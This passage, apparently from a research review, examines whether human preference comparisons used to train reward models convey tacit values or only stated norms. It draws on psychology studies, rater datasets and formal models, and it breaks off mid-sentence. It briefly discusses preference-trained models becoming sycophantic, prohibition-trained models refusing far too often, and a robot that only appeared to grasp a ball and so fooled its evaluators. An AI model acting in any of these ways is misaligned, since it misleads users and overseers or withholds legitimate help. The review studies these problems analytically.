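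Even the form of the question changes what people report. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a building's rules about dogs and a forum's rules about comments. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. The researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments for each code and had 20 people judge each item in each of two versions of the task. In one version, people never saw the code and only said which of the three features were present. If a person reported any of them, the researchers counted that as a judgment that the item broke the code. In the other version, people read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their verdict.

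People who judged the rule directly found fewer violations than people who labelled features, though logically both versions should have produced the same number. The gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and less than 8 for clothing and comments. Telling the feature labellers what the judgment was for, such as whether a meal was "healthy and wholesome", did not remove the gap.

This supports the idea that a task's wording shapes people's judgments, but it doesn't fit the norm-breach account well, because people were less likely to report a breach when they had a norm in mind. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people gave borderline cases the benefit of the doubt because a wrong verdict may harm someone, while a wrong description does little harm. This leniency might not carry over to chatbot answers, since a rater who picks one reply over another isn't accusing anyone.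 The study therefore doesn't show that raters are especially alert to breaches.

### Noticing what is missing

Pigeons learn when to peck a lighted key more easily if a black dot marks the rewarded trials than if it marks the unrewarded ones. The psychologists Jenkins and Sainsbury reported this around 1970, and it is now called the feature-positive effect. In *Production and perception rules underlying visual patterns*, pigeons likewise learned faster when they had to peck images with a colour flaw than images without one. People show a similar asymmetry when they search a display. They find a circle with a line through it equally fast however many plain circles surround it, but they take longer to find a plain circle among crossed ones with each circle added.

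However, only some kinds of faults are easy to notice. None of the eight pigeons reliably learned to detect a flaw in a pattern's structure, even after 3,960 trials. A canned reply may have a similar flaw, with nothing wrong in any one sentence. Pigeons are very different from human raters, but the result is a reason not to assume that every fault is easy to see.

Consumer researchers study a closer parallel called omission neglect, in which people judge something as though only what they have read about it mattered. Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003), in *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, gave 171 students comments on four attributes of a bicycle. Some read about its cornering, comfort, frame and styling, and others about its components, warranty, weight and ride. After 90 seconds the researchers took the comments away and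 asked which attributes matter most in judging any bicycle. On average, students named 2.25 of the four attributes they had read about and 1.23 of the other group's four.

If raters behave like these students, they will judge a reply by the qualities it brings to mind. Someone who reads an accurate, well-organized answer to a question about a diagnosis will think about accuracy and organization, and may never consider whether the answer responds to the fear of the person who asked. Raters could overlook hard-to-name values most often, because they have no label in mind that would prompt them to look for those values.

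But omission neglect supports the norm-breach account only if faults are usually things an answer contains and merits are usually things it leaves out, and often the reverse is true. In the dead dog example, the plainer reply is better partly because it asks "What was he called?", and the other is worse partly because it says nothing about this particular animal. Whether the comments were favourable or unfavourable, the students also overrated the attributes they had read about. Omission neglect does predict that raters will overlook a merit that neither answer has. For example, few people would have noticed if neither reply had asked the dog's name.

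Seeing two answers together may also reduce the neglect. In a second experiment, 83 students read about a car described by its price and three good features. Half of them also read about another car, described by its price and six different good features. Those who read about both cars gave less excessive weight to what they had read about the first and judged it less extremely. Similarly, a rater who sees one reply ask the dog's name may realize that the other doesn't.

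Comparing answers can itself distort judgement, though. In *The Effects of Incomplete Information on Consumer Choice* (2000), Ran Kivetz and Itamar Simonson found that people comparing incompletely described products tended to favour whichever was better on the attributes described for both. Raters can compare any two replies on accuracy or length, but they may find it harder to decide how much to value a quality that appears in only one.

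Knowledge of the subject helps as well. The 18 students who knew most about bicycles showed no reliable tendency to favour the attributes they had read about, though this is a small group. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions (2022)* reports that a good mood made people more sensitive to missing product information. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues found that students who thought about their criteria before seeing a product were less prone to this neglect. Guidelines could do the same for raters, but only for merits that the guidelines mention, so they might make raters more thorough about stated values without helping them notice unstated ones.

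### Bad features count for more

Even when a rater sees an answer's merits and faults equally clearly, the faults may weigh more. In *Differential weighting of positive and negative traits in impression formation (1973)*, 59 students judged people from descriptions that mixed good and bad adjectives. In one group, the bad adjectives counted twice as much as the good ones. The experiment tested whether bad traits have more influence because they are more novel, by varying the students' earlier exposure to the adjectives. If novelty is part of the reason, faults such as factual errors may stand out more as chatbots improve and make them less often.

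Roy Baumeister and colleagues' *Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (2001) collected many findings, from close relationships to learning, that bad events affect people more than good ones. But John Skowronski and Donal Carlston found in *Social Judgment and Social Memory* (1987) that the asymmetry can reverse. Bad behaviour counted for more when people judged someone's honesty, but good performance counted for more when they judged intelligence. They explained that dishonest people often behave honestly, so an honest act is weak evidence of honesty, whereas someone can't solve a very hard problem without the ability to do so.

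Which pattern applies to AI answers probably depends on what the rater takes the answer to reveal. One fabricated citation, like a lie, may be enough to discredit an otherwise excellent reply. Consoling someone well is more like solving a hard problem: one sentence showing real understanding of the woman's situation could outweigh a clumsy phrase elsewhere, because a writer who did not understand would be unlikely to produce it. Negativity bias therefore supports the norm-breach account more on honesty and safety than on tact or insight, where the recognition account makes its strongest claims.

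Faults of any kind, written or unwritten, can weigh more than merits. Research on two kinds of moral rule links this to stated norms. In *Proscriptive Versus Prescriptive Morality* (2009), Ronnie Janoff-Bulman, Sana Sheikh and Sebastian Hepp compared how people think about what one should not do and what one should do. People saw prohibitions as concrete and mandatory, and positive duties as more abstract and discretionary, though no less important to morality overall.

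Prohibitions are likely to be over-represented in guidelines and moral talk because concrete rules are easier to write down. Anyone can follow "Do not tell her that nothing could have saved the dog", whereas "Comfort her" gives an aim with almost no guidance on how to achieve it. If raters are also stricter about prohibitions, their choices will lean towards the part of morality that people have already put into words. This is probably the best argument for linking the claim about faults to the claim about stated norms. However, these studies concern how people think about moral rules in general, and none of the participants compared two pieces of writing.

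### Choosing what one can justify

A choice can favour the consideration that is easiest to defend, as Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic showed in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988). They asked people to choose between two road safety programmes, one with 500 casualties a year at a cost of $55 million and the other with 570 casualties at a cost of $12 million. About two thirds chose the programme with fewer casualties. Other people saw the same figures with one missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only about 4% of their answers implied a preference for the same programme.

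This is the prominence effect, in which people who have to choose tend to pick the option that is better on the most important attribute, even if they would accept a different trade-off when setting a price. Anyone will accept saving lives as a reason, but it is hard to say aloud that 70 lives are not worth $43 million.

A rater may face the same kind of choice between a slightly more accurate answer and a much more tactful one. Accuracy is prominent and easy to defend. If the rater picked the more accurate answer every time, a reward model trained on those choices would give tact very little weight, although the same rater might willingly give up a minor detail for a kinder reply. If the most prominent considerations are usually the ones with familiar names, raters' choices will understate the values that don't have names.

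*Reason-Based Choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) sets out the wider theory that people settle difficult choices by looking for reasons. One of its main examples would count against the norm-breach account. Shafir asked people to decide a custody case between an unremarkable parent and one with both striking strengths and striking weaknesses. A majority picked the second parent both when asked who should get custody and when asked who should be denied it. People seemed to look for merits when choosing and for faults when rejecting. Since raters usually say which answer is better, they too should look mainly for merits. But *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), a large replication project, did not reproduce the custody result, so it is weak evidence for either side.

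Justification matters more when someone asks for it. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked some students to think about their reasons before choosing a poster to take home. These students chose different kinds of poster from the other students and were less satisfied with them three weeks later. Plausibly, they chose the posters they could most easily find reasons for. Raters who must write an explanation for every choice could do something similar. A user who just clicks on the better of two replies has less need to justify the choice, even privately.

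### What raters wrote when someone asked why

HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset that the chip company Nvidia released with a paper of the same name (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), contains both raters' choices and their written reasons. Three to five raters compared each of most pairs of answers. They first scored each answer separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then said which answer was better and by how much, and wrote a justification.

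Their guidelines ranked following the user's instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. Raters were to favour the higher priority when these conflicted, and the shorter answer when two were otherwise tied.

Wang and colleagues later used a language model to check which of 24 factors the justifications mentioned. It found that 90.1% mentioned something close to the five attributes the raters had just scored, such as how informative or well written an answer was. Only 5.9% mentioned style, which included friendliness and humour, and 1.4% mentioned a form of sycophancy, such as agreement with the user's beliefs. Empathy appeared in 0.5% and politeness in 0.6%.

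Earlier research had found that style and sycophancy influence people's judgments considerably. Wang and colleagues take their low figures as a sign that the guidance worked and raters concentrated on substance. If so, this closely fits the first mechanism of the norm-breach account, because the company wrote down what should count and raters looked for it.

The figures would look much the same if the guidance had changed only the reasons raters wrote down. Someone who preferred a reply because it flattered the user would be unlikely to say so to an employer who had asked about correctness. They need not be hiding anything, just as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were not when they explained their choice of stockings. Nvidia's raters had just scored five named attributes, and their guidelines included sample justifications, so they could easily think of acceptable reasons.

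The order of the answers may also have influenced raters in this dataset. They preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, so order may have had no influence. If order did influence raters, counting the reasons they gave would not reveal it.

The low figure for empathy could also reflect the tasks. The prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share, and a request for an itinerary or code rarely calls for empathy. We therefore can't conclude from the 0.5% that raters don't care how an answer treats a person in distress.

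When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Comparing the answers side by side may have revealed something the five-point scale left out. But the scale is coarse, and the guidelines told raters to break ties by formatting, clarity and length, so stated norms rather than tacit values could explain many of these preferences.

Wang and colleagues also trained models to write a justification and then name the better answer. These models scored 88.1 on RewardBench, which tests how often a model picks the better of two answers, while models of the same design trained only to name the winner scored 90.0. The lower score seems to favour the view that the reasons were partly a rationalization, since learning reasons that explained the choices well might be expected to help. However, most of the loss came from mathematics and coding,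 where training on the reasons lowered the score from 90.9 to 84.9. On difficult comparisons of ordinary chat, it raised the score from 80.0 to 82.2. The reasons may therefore have contained useful information about the comparisons where they would be hardest to give.

To find out what drove these choices, a developer would have to change the guidelines and see whether the choices changed too, or only the explanations.

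### The argument from prohibitions

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, gives a theoretical reason to prefer feedback about faults. The title refers to the old idea of approaching what is good by ruling out what is not. Cheng proposes an explanation for existing experiments and reports no new ones.

Cheng argues that when raters say which answer is better, they draw on preferences that depend on context and on one another. The right amount of detail depends on what the user already knows, and it affects what counts as helpful, which affects what counts as concise. No finite list of rules or examples could capture all of this. A choice between A and B reduces it to a single bit, which may reflect only a crude correlate of quality, such as agreement with the user. Cheng thinks this is why training on preferences tends to make models sycophantic, and that collecting more comparisons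 will not solve the problem.

On this argument, asking what is wrong with an answer gives different results. An answer either contains a given error, such as contradicting itself or naming the wrong capital of Germany, or it does not. Cheng describes constraints against such errors as discrete, independent of one another, checkable and stable across contexts. Each one rules out some answers, and adding another never lets a bad answer back in. With enough of them, almost any answer that remains should be acceptable.

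Cheng supports this with several studies in which training on negative examples worked surprisingly well. In one, researchers penalized a model's incorrect mathematical reasoning without rewarding correct reasoning, and matched the results of standard methods. The model could improve because it already had some tendency to produce good answers, which became more likely as training made bad ones less likely.

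Cheng's argument shares the norm-breach account's emphasis on faults, but it does not support that account because it starts from nearly the opposite view of raters. Cheng holds that someone who says which answer is better consults rich, context-dependent values that no set of rules could specify, but that a binary choice fails to transmit them. Cheng therefore accepts the recognition argument's premise that people respond to values they cannot fully state, but doubts that a model can learn those values from comparisons.

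Cheng's practical proposal also makes little sense if the norm-breach account is right. Cheng wants developers to ask raters "what is wrong?" instead of "which is better?" because the two questions are supposed to elicit different information. If raters already chose mainly by stated prohibitions, the change would make much less difference. So the argument supports collecting negative feedback, at least for some purposes, but gives no evidence about what raters notice when they compare two answers.

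Negative feedback also has limits. A refusal breaks very few prohibitions, so a model that had learned only what to avoid might refuse far too often. Developers could forbid unnecessary refusals, but deciding which are unnecessary requires judgment about the context, which the method was meant to avoid. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and an appropriate tone may be hard to specify through prohibitions, and would have models learn them from preferences.

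Values that text leaves out pose a further difficulty, because ruling out bad answers can produce a good one only if the model was already fairly likely to give it. This condition is often met in mathematics. But if people seldom write down what makes a reply consoling, and the model has not learned it from novels and letters, prohibitions will not teach it. Even if the better reply to the woman whose dog died were among the remaining answers, the training would not favour it over a bland reply that breaks no rule.

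### Faults that nobody has written down

Most of Cheng's examples of faults are easy to check, but many faults people notice in conversation are not. A reply can be condescending, glib or slightly too familiar, and a sentence that has one of these faults in one exchange may be fine in another. If raters respond to such faults, they may be judging answers by what is wrong with them while still using knowledge that no document contains.

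Some of these faults, such as a cheerful reply to news of a death, break norms that nobody has stated. Almost every rater would notice that fault. The feature-positive effect predicts a strong reaction because the fault is present in the answer, and negativity bias predicts one because it is bad, whether or not anyone has written the rule down. A reward model trained on enough choices like this could learn an unwritten norm entirely from people's dislike of seeing it broken. These two of the four mechanisms are therefore compatible with the recognition account, provided that it includes faults people cannot state as well as merits.

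A defender of the norm-breach account can answer that anyone could write down the rule about cheerfulness if asked. The harder cases are norms that people can name without being able to say what would satisfy them. For example, nearly everyone would agree that a chatbot should not be condescending. But to apply that rule, a rater has to judge what the user already knows and how an explanation will sound to them, and knowing the definition of condescension is not enough to make that judgment.

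Balagopalan and colleagues' study of invented codes shows that this kind of judgment can be difficult to replace even when the rule is simple. A short written rubric that listed three features and counted any of them as a violation should have reproduced people's verdicts on the rule exactly, but it was consistently harsher than they were. Training models on the feature labels reduced their accuracy as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the verdicts in their training data would have. Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that normative judgment is "a holistic process". That favours the recognition account, although people were lenient in borderline cases regularly enough that a further rule might describe when they were.

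If a norm's wording leaves out what a person needs to apply it, the value behind it is partly tacit even though it has a name, and the two accounts overlap. Comparisons would add no new value to a list that already included "do not condescend", but they could convey which answers count as condescending. That might greatly help a developer whose AI judge applies the term too broadly and marks down every simple explanation.

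Raters' unwritten understanding of a norm would be worth much less if it differed from one rater to the next. Röttger and colleagues point out that guidelines always have gaps, which people have to fill with their own judgment. In their study, the group given a short definition of hate speech was free to apply whatever unwritten understanding of it they had, yet they agreed no more than people who reported their personal feelings, so they were not all recognizing the same standard. Hate speech is unusually contested, and people may agree far more about condescension or a tactless remark to someone in mourning. But if they don't, a reward model trained on their pooled choices will learn mostly the parts of the norm on which they agree, and these may well be the parts already written down.

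## What a comparison between two answers can and cannot convey

Even if raters respond to a tacit value whenever an answer reflects it, their choices may not convey it. A reward model learns from the differences between the answers people happened to compare, and raters who care about quite different things can make the same choices between those answers.

### Two weights behind one choice

Let s stand for how well an answer complies with stated norms, and t for how well it honours some tacit value. Suppose a rater scores each answer by a weighted sum of the two. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives

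P(A preferred) = sigmoid(wₛ·Δs + wₜ·Δt),

where Δs and Δt are A's leads over B in s and t, and the weights wₛ and wₜ are how strongly the rater responds to each. The norm-breach account, in its purest form, holds that wₜ is zero.

A rater with wₛ = 2 and wₜ = 0.5 responds to both stated norms (s) and the tacit value (t), but four times as strongly to stated norms. This rater picks A 62% of the time if A leads by one unit in t alone, and 88% of the time if A leads by one unit in s alone. If A leads by one unit in s and B leads by one unit in t, the rater picks A 82% of the time. Someone who saw only such conflicts could easily conclude that only stated norms mattered to the rater, even though the tacit value also affects the choice.

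If A leads on both the stated norms and the tacit value, the rater picks it 92% of the time, since the weights add up to 2.5. A rater who responded only to the stated norms (wₛ = 2.5) or only to the tacit value (wₜ = 2.5) would pick A just as often.

| How the answers differ (one unit each) | wₛ = 2, wₜ = 0.5 | wₛ = 2.5, wₜ = 0 | wₛ = 0, wₜ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leads in t only | 62% | 50% | 92% |
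| A leads in s only | 88% | 92% | 50% |
| A leads in both | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| A leads in s, B leads in t | 82% | 92% | 8% |

*Chance that each rater picks A.*

If one answer leads by the same amount in both s and t in every pair, these three raters produce the same data, and collecting more of it will not distinguish them. The usual condition for recovering the weights, given in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), is that the differences between answers must span every dimension. With two attributes, this means that the points (Δs, Δt), one for each pair, must not all lie on a single line through the origin. The condition fails if s and t always rise and fall in the same proportion. It also fails if t never differs within a pair, because wₜ is then always multiplied by zero and could have any value.

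Ordinary feedback may come close to this. A model that writes well tends to follow the published advice on consoling people and also to pay attention to the person, while a weak model does neither. The two replies about the dog are unusual because both fit the stated advice.

A few comparisons in which s and t diverge may not be enough to show whether a rater cares about the tacit value. Suppose one answer leads by one unit in both s and t in 950 of 1,000 comparisons, and by one unit in t alone in the other 50. A rater with wₜ = 0.5 would pick the answer that better honours the tacit value in about 31 of those 50. A rater indifferent to the tacit value would pick that answer 25 times on average, but would pick it 31 or more times by luck about 6% of the time. So a thousand comparisons could leave the two accounts almost equally credible.

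A developer can improve on this by choosing the pairs. Having a model write answers costs far less than having people compare them, so *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) proposes generating many answers and sending raters only the most informative pairs. For detecting a tacit value, these would be pairs that are equal in s and different in t. The method uses a numerical representation of each answer's text, so nobody has to name t, but the representation has to capture it.

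### Answers that never differ on a value

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. A dataset can measure a preference for a feature only if the two answers in some pairs differ on that feature. If every pair contains two secular answers or two traditional ones, the dataset cannot show which kind raters prefer. Raters express a preference when the feature helps predict which answer they pick.

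To find the measurable preferences, Movva and colleagues turn each answer in a pair into a list of numbers and subtract one list from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe each difference with about four of 32 possible features. A language model looks at examples and writes a short description of each feature, such as "uses emojis". These steps don't use the raters' choices, so a developer could complete them before paying anyone to rate answers. Movva and colleagues then test which features predict the choices, allowing for differences in length.

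They applied the method to two datasets. In both, raters were told to start "values-guided" conversations with a chatbot. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains feedback from 1,500 people, who had no guidelines on what makes a response good. Zhang, Milli and colleagues introduced the other dataset, Community Alignment, in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). It contains more than 233,000 comparisons by people in five countries.

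PRISM's answers differed mainly in style, tone and refusal. On abortion or religion, for example, some gave substantive information and others were refusals. Community Alignment's answers had a fairly consistent style and differed more in content and values. Some offered concrete steps while others gave advice about mindset, and some were optimistic while others were critical. Movva and colleagues think the likely reason is that PRISM's answers were sampled independently from 21 models, while Community Alignment's came from one model prompted to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values".

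The expressed preferences differed accordingly. In PRISM, answers that refused to give an opinion on a controversial topic won 14 percentage points less often, and those that asserted a definite opinion won 8 points less often. In Community Alignment, answers that stressed practical steps won 17 points more often, and those that stressed sustainability won 34 points less often. These are correlations, and something else about the answers may have caused raters' choices. Someone who had only PRISM might conclude that raters care mostly about neutrality and refusals, both of which developers' rulebooks discuss at length. That would seem to support the norm-breach account, but the raters had few other differences to choose between.

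Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirmed their faith, and others would want a secular one saying that healing takes time. If the model almost never writes the religious reply, raters have almost no chance to choose it.

The answers a person compares often leave out some values. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models on everyday requests, using two dimensions along which values differ around the world. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression. When they sampled four answers in the usual way, the set included a traditional answer 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time, averaged across models. Asking a model for diverse values raised these figures to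 60% and 53%. Making the sampling more random did not reliably help, since it varies the words more than the values.

They then tested what a model could learn from choices between ordinary answers and from choices between deliberately varied ones. An AI judge stood in for the rater and always picked the answer closer to one chosen value, such as traditional over secular. This kept the preference fixed while the answers changed. Models fine-tuned on choices between ordinary answers, including PRISM's own, beat the original model on that value only about half the time, which is close to chance. With deliberately varied answers, they beat it about 70% to 90% of the time. The judge agreed with hand-labelled examples only 86% of the time on one dimension and 78% on the other, but the same judge labelled all the datasets.

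This is strong evidence that a model can fail to learn a clear preference because the answers don't vary enough. But the values in the experiment had names, and the remedy was a written request for variety. A model asked for "diverse values" may vary mainly the values people have named. It could give the woman whose dog died a religious reply, a practical one, a stoical one and a sentimental one, and all four could be equally inattentive to her. This variety would not make a tacit value measurable. It would also be hard to check whether the answers varied in such a value, since 32 features with one-line descriptions could easily miss the difference between the two replies in the example.

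### Caring little and noticing little

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that a comparison can be hard because the two answers are close in value, or because an important difference between them is hard to see. So if the answers do differ in t, and raters choose the better one only 62% of the time, they may care about t only a little, or they may care a lot but often miss the difference. In both cases the votes split almost evenly, and a standard reward model treats the answers as nearly equal.

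In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice (the quantity that the sigmoid turns into a probability) are

η + β·Δ*,

where Δ* is the difference in value a rater would see after full deliberation, β is the attention the rater gives it, and η is a default tendency, such as favouring the first answer. The rater with wₜ = 0.5 might care about the tacit value a quarter as much as about stated norms. Or the rater might care about both equally, with a full weight of 2, but take in only a quarter of the difference in t. Xing proves that, in general, comparisons alone cannot separate value, attention and default tendencies.

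Low attention also increases the number of comparisons needed to learn even the direction of a preference. That number grows with the inverse square of attention, so raters who notice a quarter as much must make about sixteen times as many comparisons. If attention varies from pair to pair, a reward model can rank a worse answer above a better one, even when most raters chose the better answer in every pair.

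Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. If each chatbot had a single underlying score, its lead over a rival could be calculated from how both did against a third chatbot. The votes departed from this pattern by more than chance would explain, as expected if attention were uneven. Groups of voters with different tastes could produce similar departures, so this does not show that uneven attention was the cause. In a separate dataset of perceptual judgments, response times gave information about the size of differences that was missing from the choices. Timing raters might therefore help to separate close comparisons from ones with a hidden difference.

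A rater can also be mistaken about what they see. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand trying to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to have grasped it, so the evaluators approved. In the model Lang and Forré propose, people judge the features they believe are present. A developer who knows those beliefs can recover the evaluators' values completely if the beliefs cover all the combinations of features that can occur. Otherwise, some ambiguity may remain.

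Comparisons can convey a tacit value only if the answers really differ in t and raters perceive the difference. A rater who mistakes a stock phrase for sincere attention will reward the phrase. Lang and Forré also allow that people may lack full access to their own weights, and note that researchers usually assume that people's choices reflect the weights anyway. That assumption, a premise of the mathematics, is the recognition account's main claim.

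### What training does to a missing value

It may not matter which weights a reward model has learned as long as it only predicts choices between answers like those it has seen. In the table, all three raters agree when the same answer is higher in both s and t. The weights start to matter when a developer trains a chatbot to earn high scores from the reward model, because training can produce new answers with very high s and low t. A reward model with wₜ = 0 will favour those answers over more balanced ones.

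*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when an AI system's objective leaves out something its designer cares about. In the paper's model, the designer values several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but the objective includes only some of them. Each attribute has a lowest possible level, and because resources are limited, raising one eventually requires lowering another. The paper proves that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective will be at its lowest level. If one were any higher, the system could reduce it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the objective includes.

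Their example is a recommendation system whose designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. All four draw on the users' limited attention. When the objective included only the first two, total value rose at first, then levelled off and fell. The same happened with every other pair.

Two conditions together guarantee that the harm can become arbitrarily large. First, going far enough in any direction must lead to states that are either impossible or worse than any given level. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Given some technical assumptions, the first condition holds if each attribute brings less and less benefit for the resources it uses.

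Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that the omitted attribute may start too low for its loss to outweigh the gain elsewhere. Suppose total value is happiness plus beauty, and a system maximizes happiness alone. In Neth's example, the world ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That is worse than starting with 3 units of each, but slightly better than starting with 2 of each. He also objects that the condition about directions excludes any measure of value that has a minimum, although optimization can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. His simpler condition for harm is that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and that reducing it to the minimum would leave things worse than they are now, whatever else improved.

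Tact in a chatbot could well meet this condition. A model trained on many novels probably already shows some tact, and for someone in mourning, perhaps no amount of extra compliance with guidelines would make up for losing all of it. But the result also requires that tact and compliance compete. Often an answer can improve in both, and then tact need not fall. They are more likely to compete in a short reply to a grieving person, where a caveat or a suggestion to seek professional help takes up a sentence and changes the tone of the rest.

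A reward model is perhaps more likely to give a tacit value too little weight than none. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that too little weight can be as bad as none, depending on which combinations of attributes are possible. In its example, people value 2a + b, where a and b are two attributes, but the AI system maximizes a + 2b. If a and b can add up to at most one, the system puts everything into b, and people get a value of 1 when they could have had 2. If the limit is instead that a² + b² cannot exceed one, the system chooses about 0.45 of a and 0.89 of b, and people get 1.79 out of a possible 2.24. A system that ignored a would have given them 1 in both cases.

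Cross and colleagues prove that an objective that includes every attribute but makes the wrong trade-offs between them can lead to the worst of the efficient outcomes. An outcome is efficient if no attribute could rise without another falling. In their illustration, a restaurant's AI system has an objective that includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet it sacrifices satisfaction completely. The proof shows only that such objectives exist, not that training is likely to produce one.

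Training on comparisons has some protection against all this. Han and colleagues describe how the usual objective penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point, so a value missing from the comparisons may survive if the model's answers already reflected it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that holding the omitted attributes constant prevents the harm, and that people can also avoid it by revising the objective as the system works, provided the changes are slow enough and the system doesn't waste resources. For a chatbot, revision could mean collecting new comparisons of the answers it gives after training. Once it starts writing compliant but tactless replies, raters may see one beside a more tactful alternative, and their choices can reveal a preference that the original pairs did not show.

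Neth suggests stopping when things seem to be getting worse. People would need an overall sense of whether things are improving, but they would not need to measure what they value. If the recognition account is right, they could have this sense even about a value they cannot state.

### What people can say but not choose

Some wishes that are easy to put into words are hard to convey by choosing between answers. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyses the two-to-five-sentence instructions that PRISM's 1,500 participants wrote for an imagined AI model. Participants often distinguished what the model should do by default from what it should do on request. One wrote that it "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked".

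Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that binary comparisons cannot capture such distinctions. This is true of a single comparison, since someone who rejects a chatty reply shows only that they disliked it in that context. The claim is too strong for a large dataset, because a reward model can take the request into account when it scores an answer. Enough comparisons, some with a request to sound human and some without, could teach it the exception. But the sentence conveys the rule at once and covers requests that nobody made during data collection. The question had invited participants to say how the AI should adapt to different contexts, so people may draw such distinctions less often unprompted.

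Absolute prohibitions are even harder to convey through comparisons. One participant wanted the AI never to recommend anything "underhanded, unfair or illegal". If both answers break this rule, a rater who must pick one can show only which is less bad. In the Bradley-Terry model, enough merit in other respects can outweigh any finite penalty for breaking a rule, whereas "never" means that no merit should. Comparisons can therefore lose part of a norm that people have stated clearly.

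Pooled choices also hide disagreement. About 15% of participants mentioned whether an AI should seem human. Of these, 57% wanted it to, 33% did not, and the rest had mixed feelings. If everyone with a definite view chose accordingly, the more human-sounding answer would win about 63% of the time. A mild preference shared by all of them would produce nearly the same result. Recording who made each choice can help distinguish these cases. PRISM links every rating to a participant, and Community Alignment has at least ten people's judgments on each of 2,582 prompts.

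Comparisons might help when people's words are ambiguous. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of participants, but some meant claims with sources, some meant the consensus of experts, and some meant facts however unpopular. Their choices between answers that differ in these ways could show which they had in mind. What people leave out is also hard to interpret because, as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note, they may not mention something that chatbots already do well.

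Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also read 50 of the conversations and found 12 responses that made factual claims; 9 of those responses contained at least one error. In two cases the participant had picked the answer with the most mistakes. In training a reward model, those choices would count in favour of the inaccurate answers. If these participants were among the 49% who had asked for truthfulness, their written instructions conveyed what they wanted better than their choices did.

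## Whether the unstated part of a judgment is a value

If a reward model predicts raters' choices better than any written criteria do, the raters were probably responding to something nobody wrote down. On the recognition account, this is a tacit value. It could also be a surface cue or an effect of how the answers were presented, such as which came first. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, for example, chose stockings partly by their place in the row.

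Surface cues are a problem for both accounts. They widen the articulation gap just as tacit values would, so a large gap does not show that comparisons convey anything useful. Under the norm-breach account, cues should matter when neither answer breaks a stated norm, but a cue might also outweigh a norm, in which case raters' choices would reflect neither their values nor the stated norms.

### Length and layout

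Raters tend to pick longer answers and answers with more formatting. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, examined MultiPref, a public dataset of 30,847 judgments by 227 raters. Answers with at least one and a half times as many words as their rivals won about 73% of the time. Answers with headings, lists or bold type also won about 73% of the time against answers without them. On LMArena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, Movva and colleagues found that such formatting raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, after allowing for length. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers written in paragraphs won 48 percentage points less often than answers with bullet points, although an estimated 18% of raters preferred paragraphs.

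The preference for longer answers is weaker in some datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports only a modest tendency to choose them. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found no difference in average length between preferred and rejected answers, but those answers all came from one model and were limited to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), so their lengths could not vary much.

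Some of the preference for length is surely reasonable. *JudgmentBench* (2026) points out that careful treatment of edge cases in legal writing may take more words. Headings help a reader looking for one step in a recipe. But *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, warns that longer, more confident or more emoji-filled answers may win votes there even when the information is no better, and that this effect is hard to separate from what users really prefer. Some visitors may not read both answers before voting.

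*Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.17 million answers on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. When asked to write answers that would attract more votes, language models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. Among real answers to the same question, votes were more closely associated with emotional appeal and memorable expression. A written rubric seems likely to miss these qualities. However, votes on these sites measure engagement, and people may vote for an answer because of a vivid line even if they would not want that answer from an adviser.

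Training can turn a moderate bias into a very strong one. Ferrara and colleagues simulated raters who tended to favour answers signed with a woman's name, by about one point on the Bradley-Terry scale. After training on these raters' choices, a model went from signing with women's names half the time to doing so 96% of the time. During training on the real MultiPref choices, the average length of a small model's answers grew from 289 to 385 tokens.

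### Why more votes cannot settle the matter

Ferrara and colleagues also prove that votes alone cannot distinguish a bias that all raters share from real quality. In their model, rater k chooses as though an answer's score were

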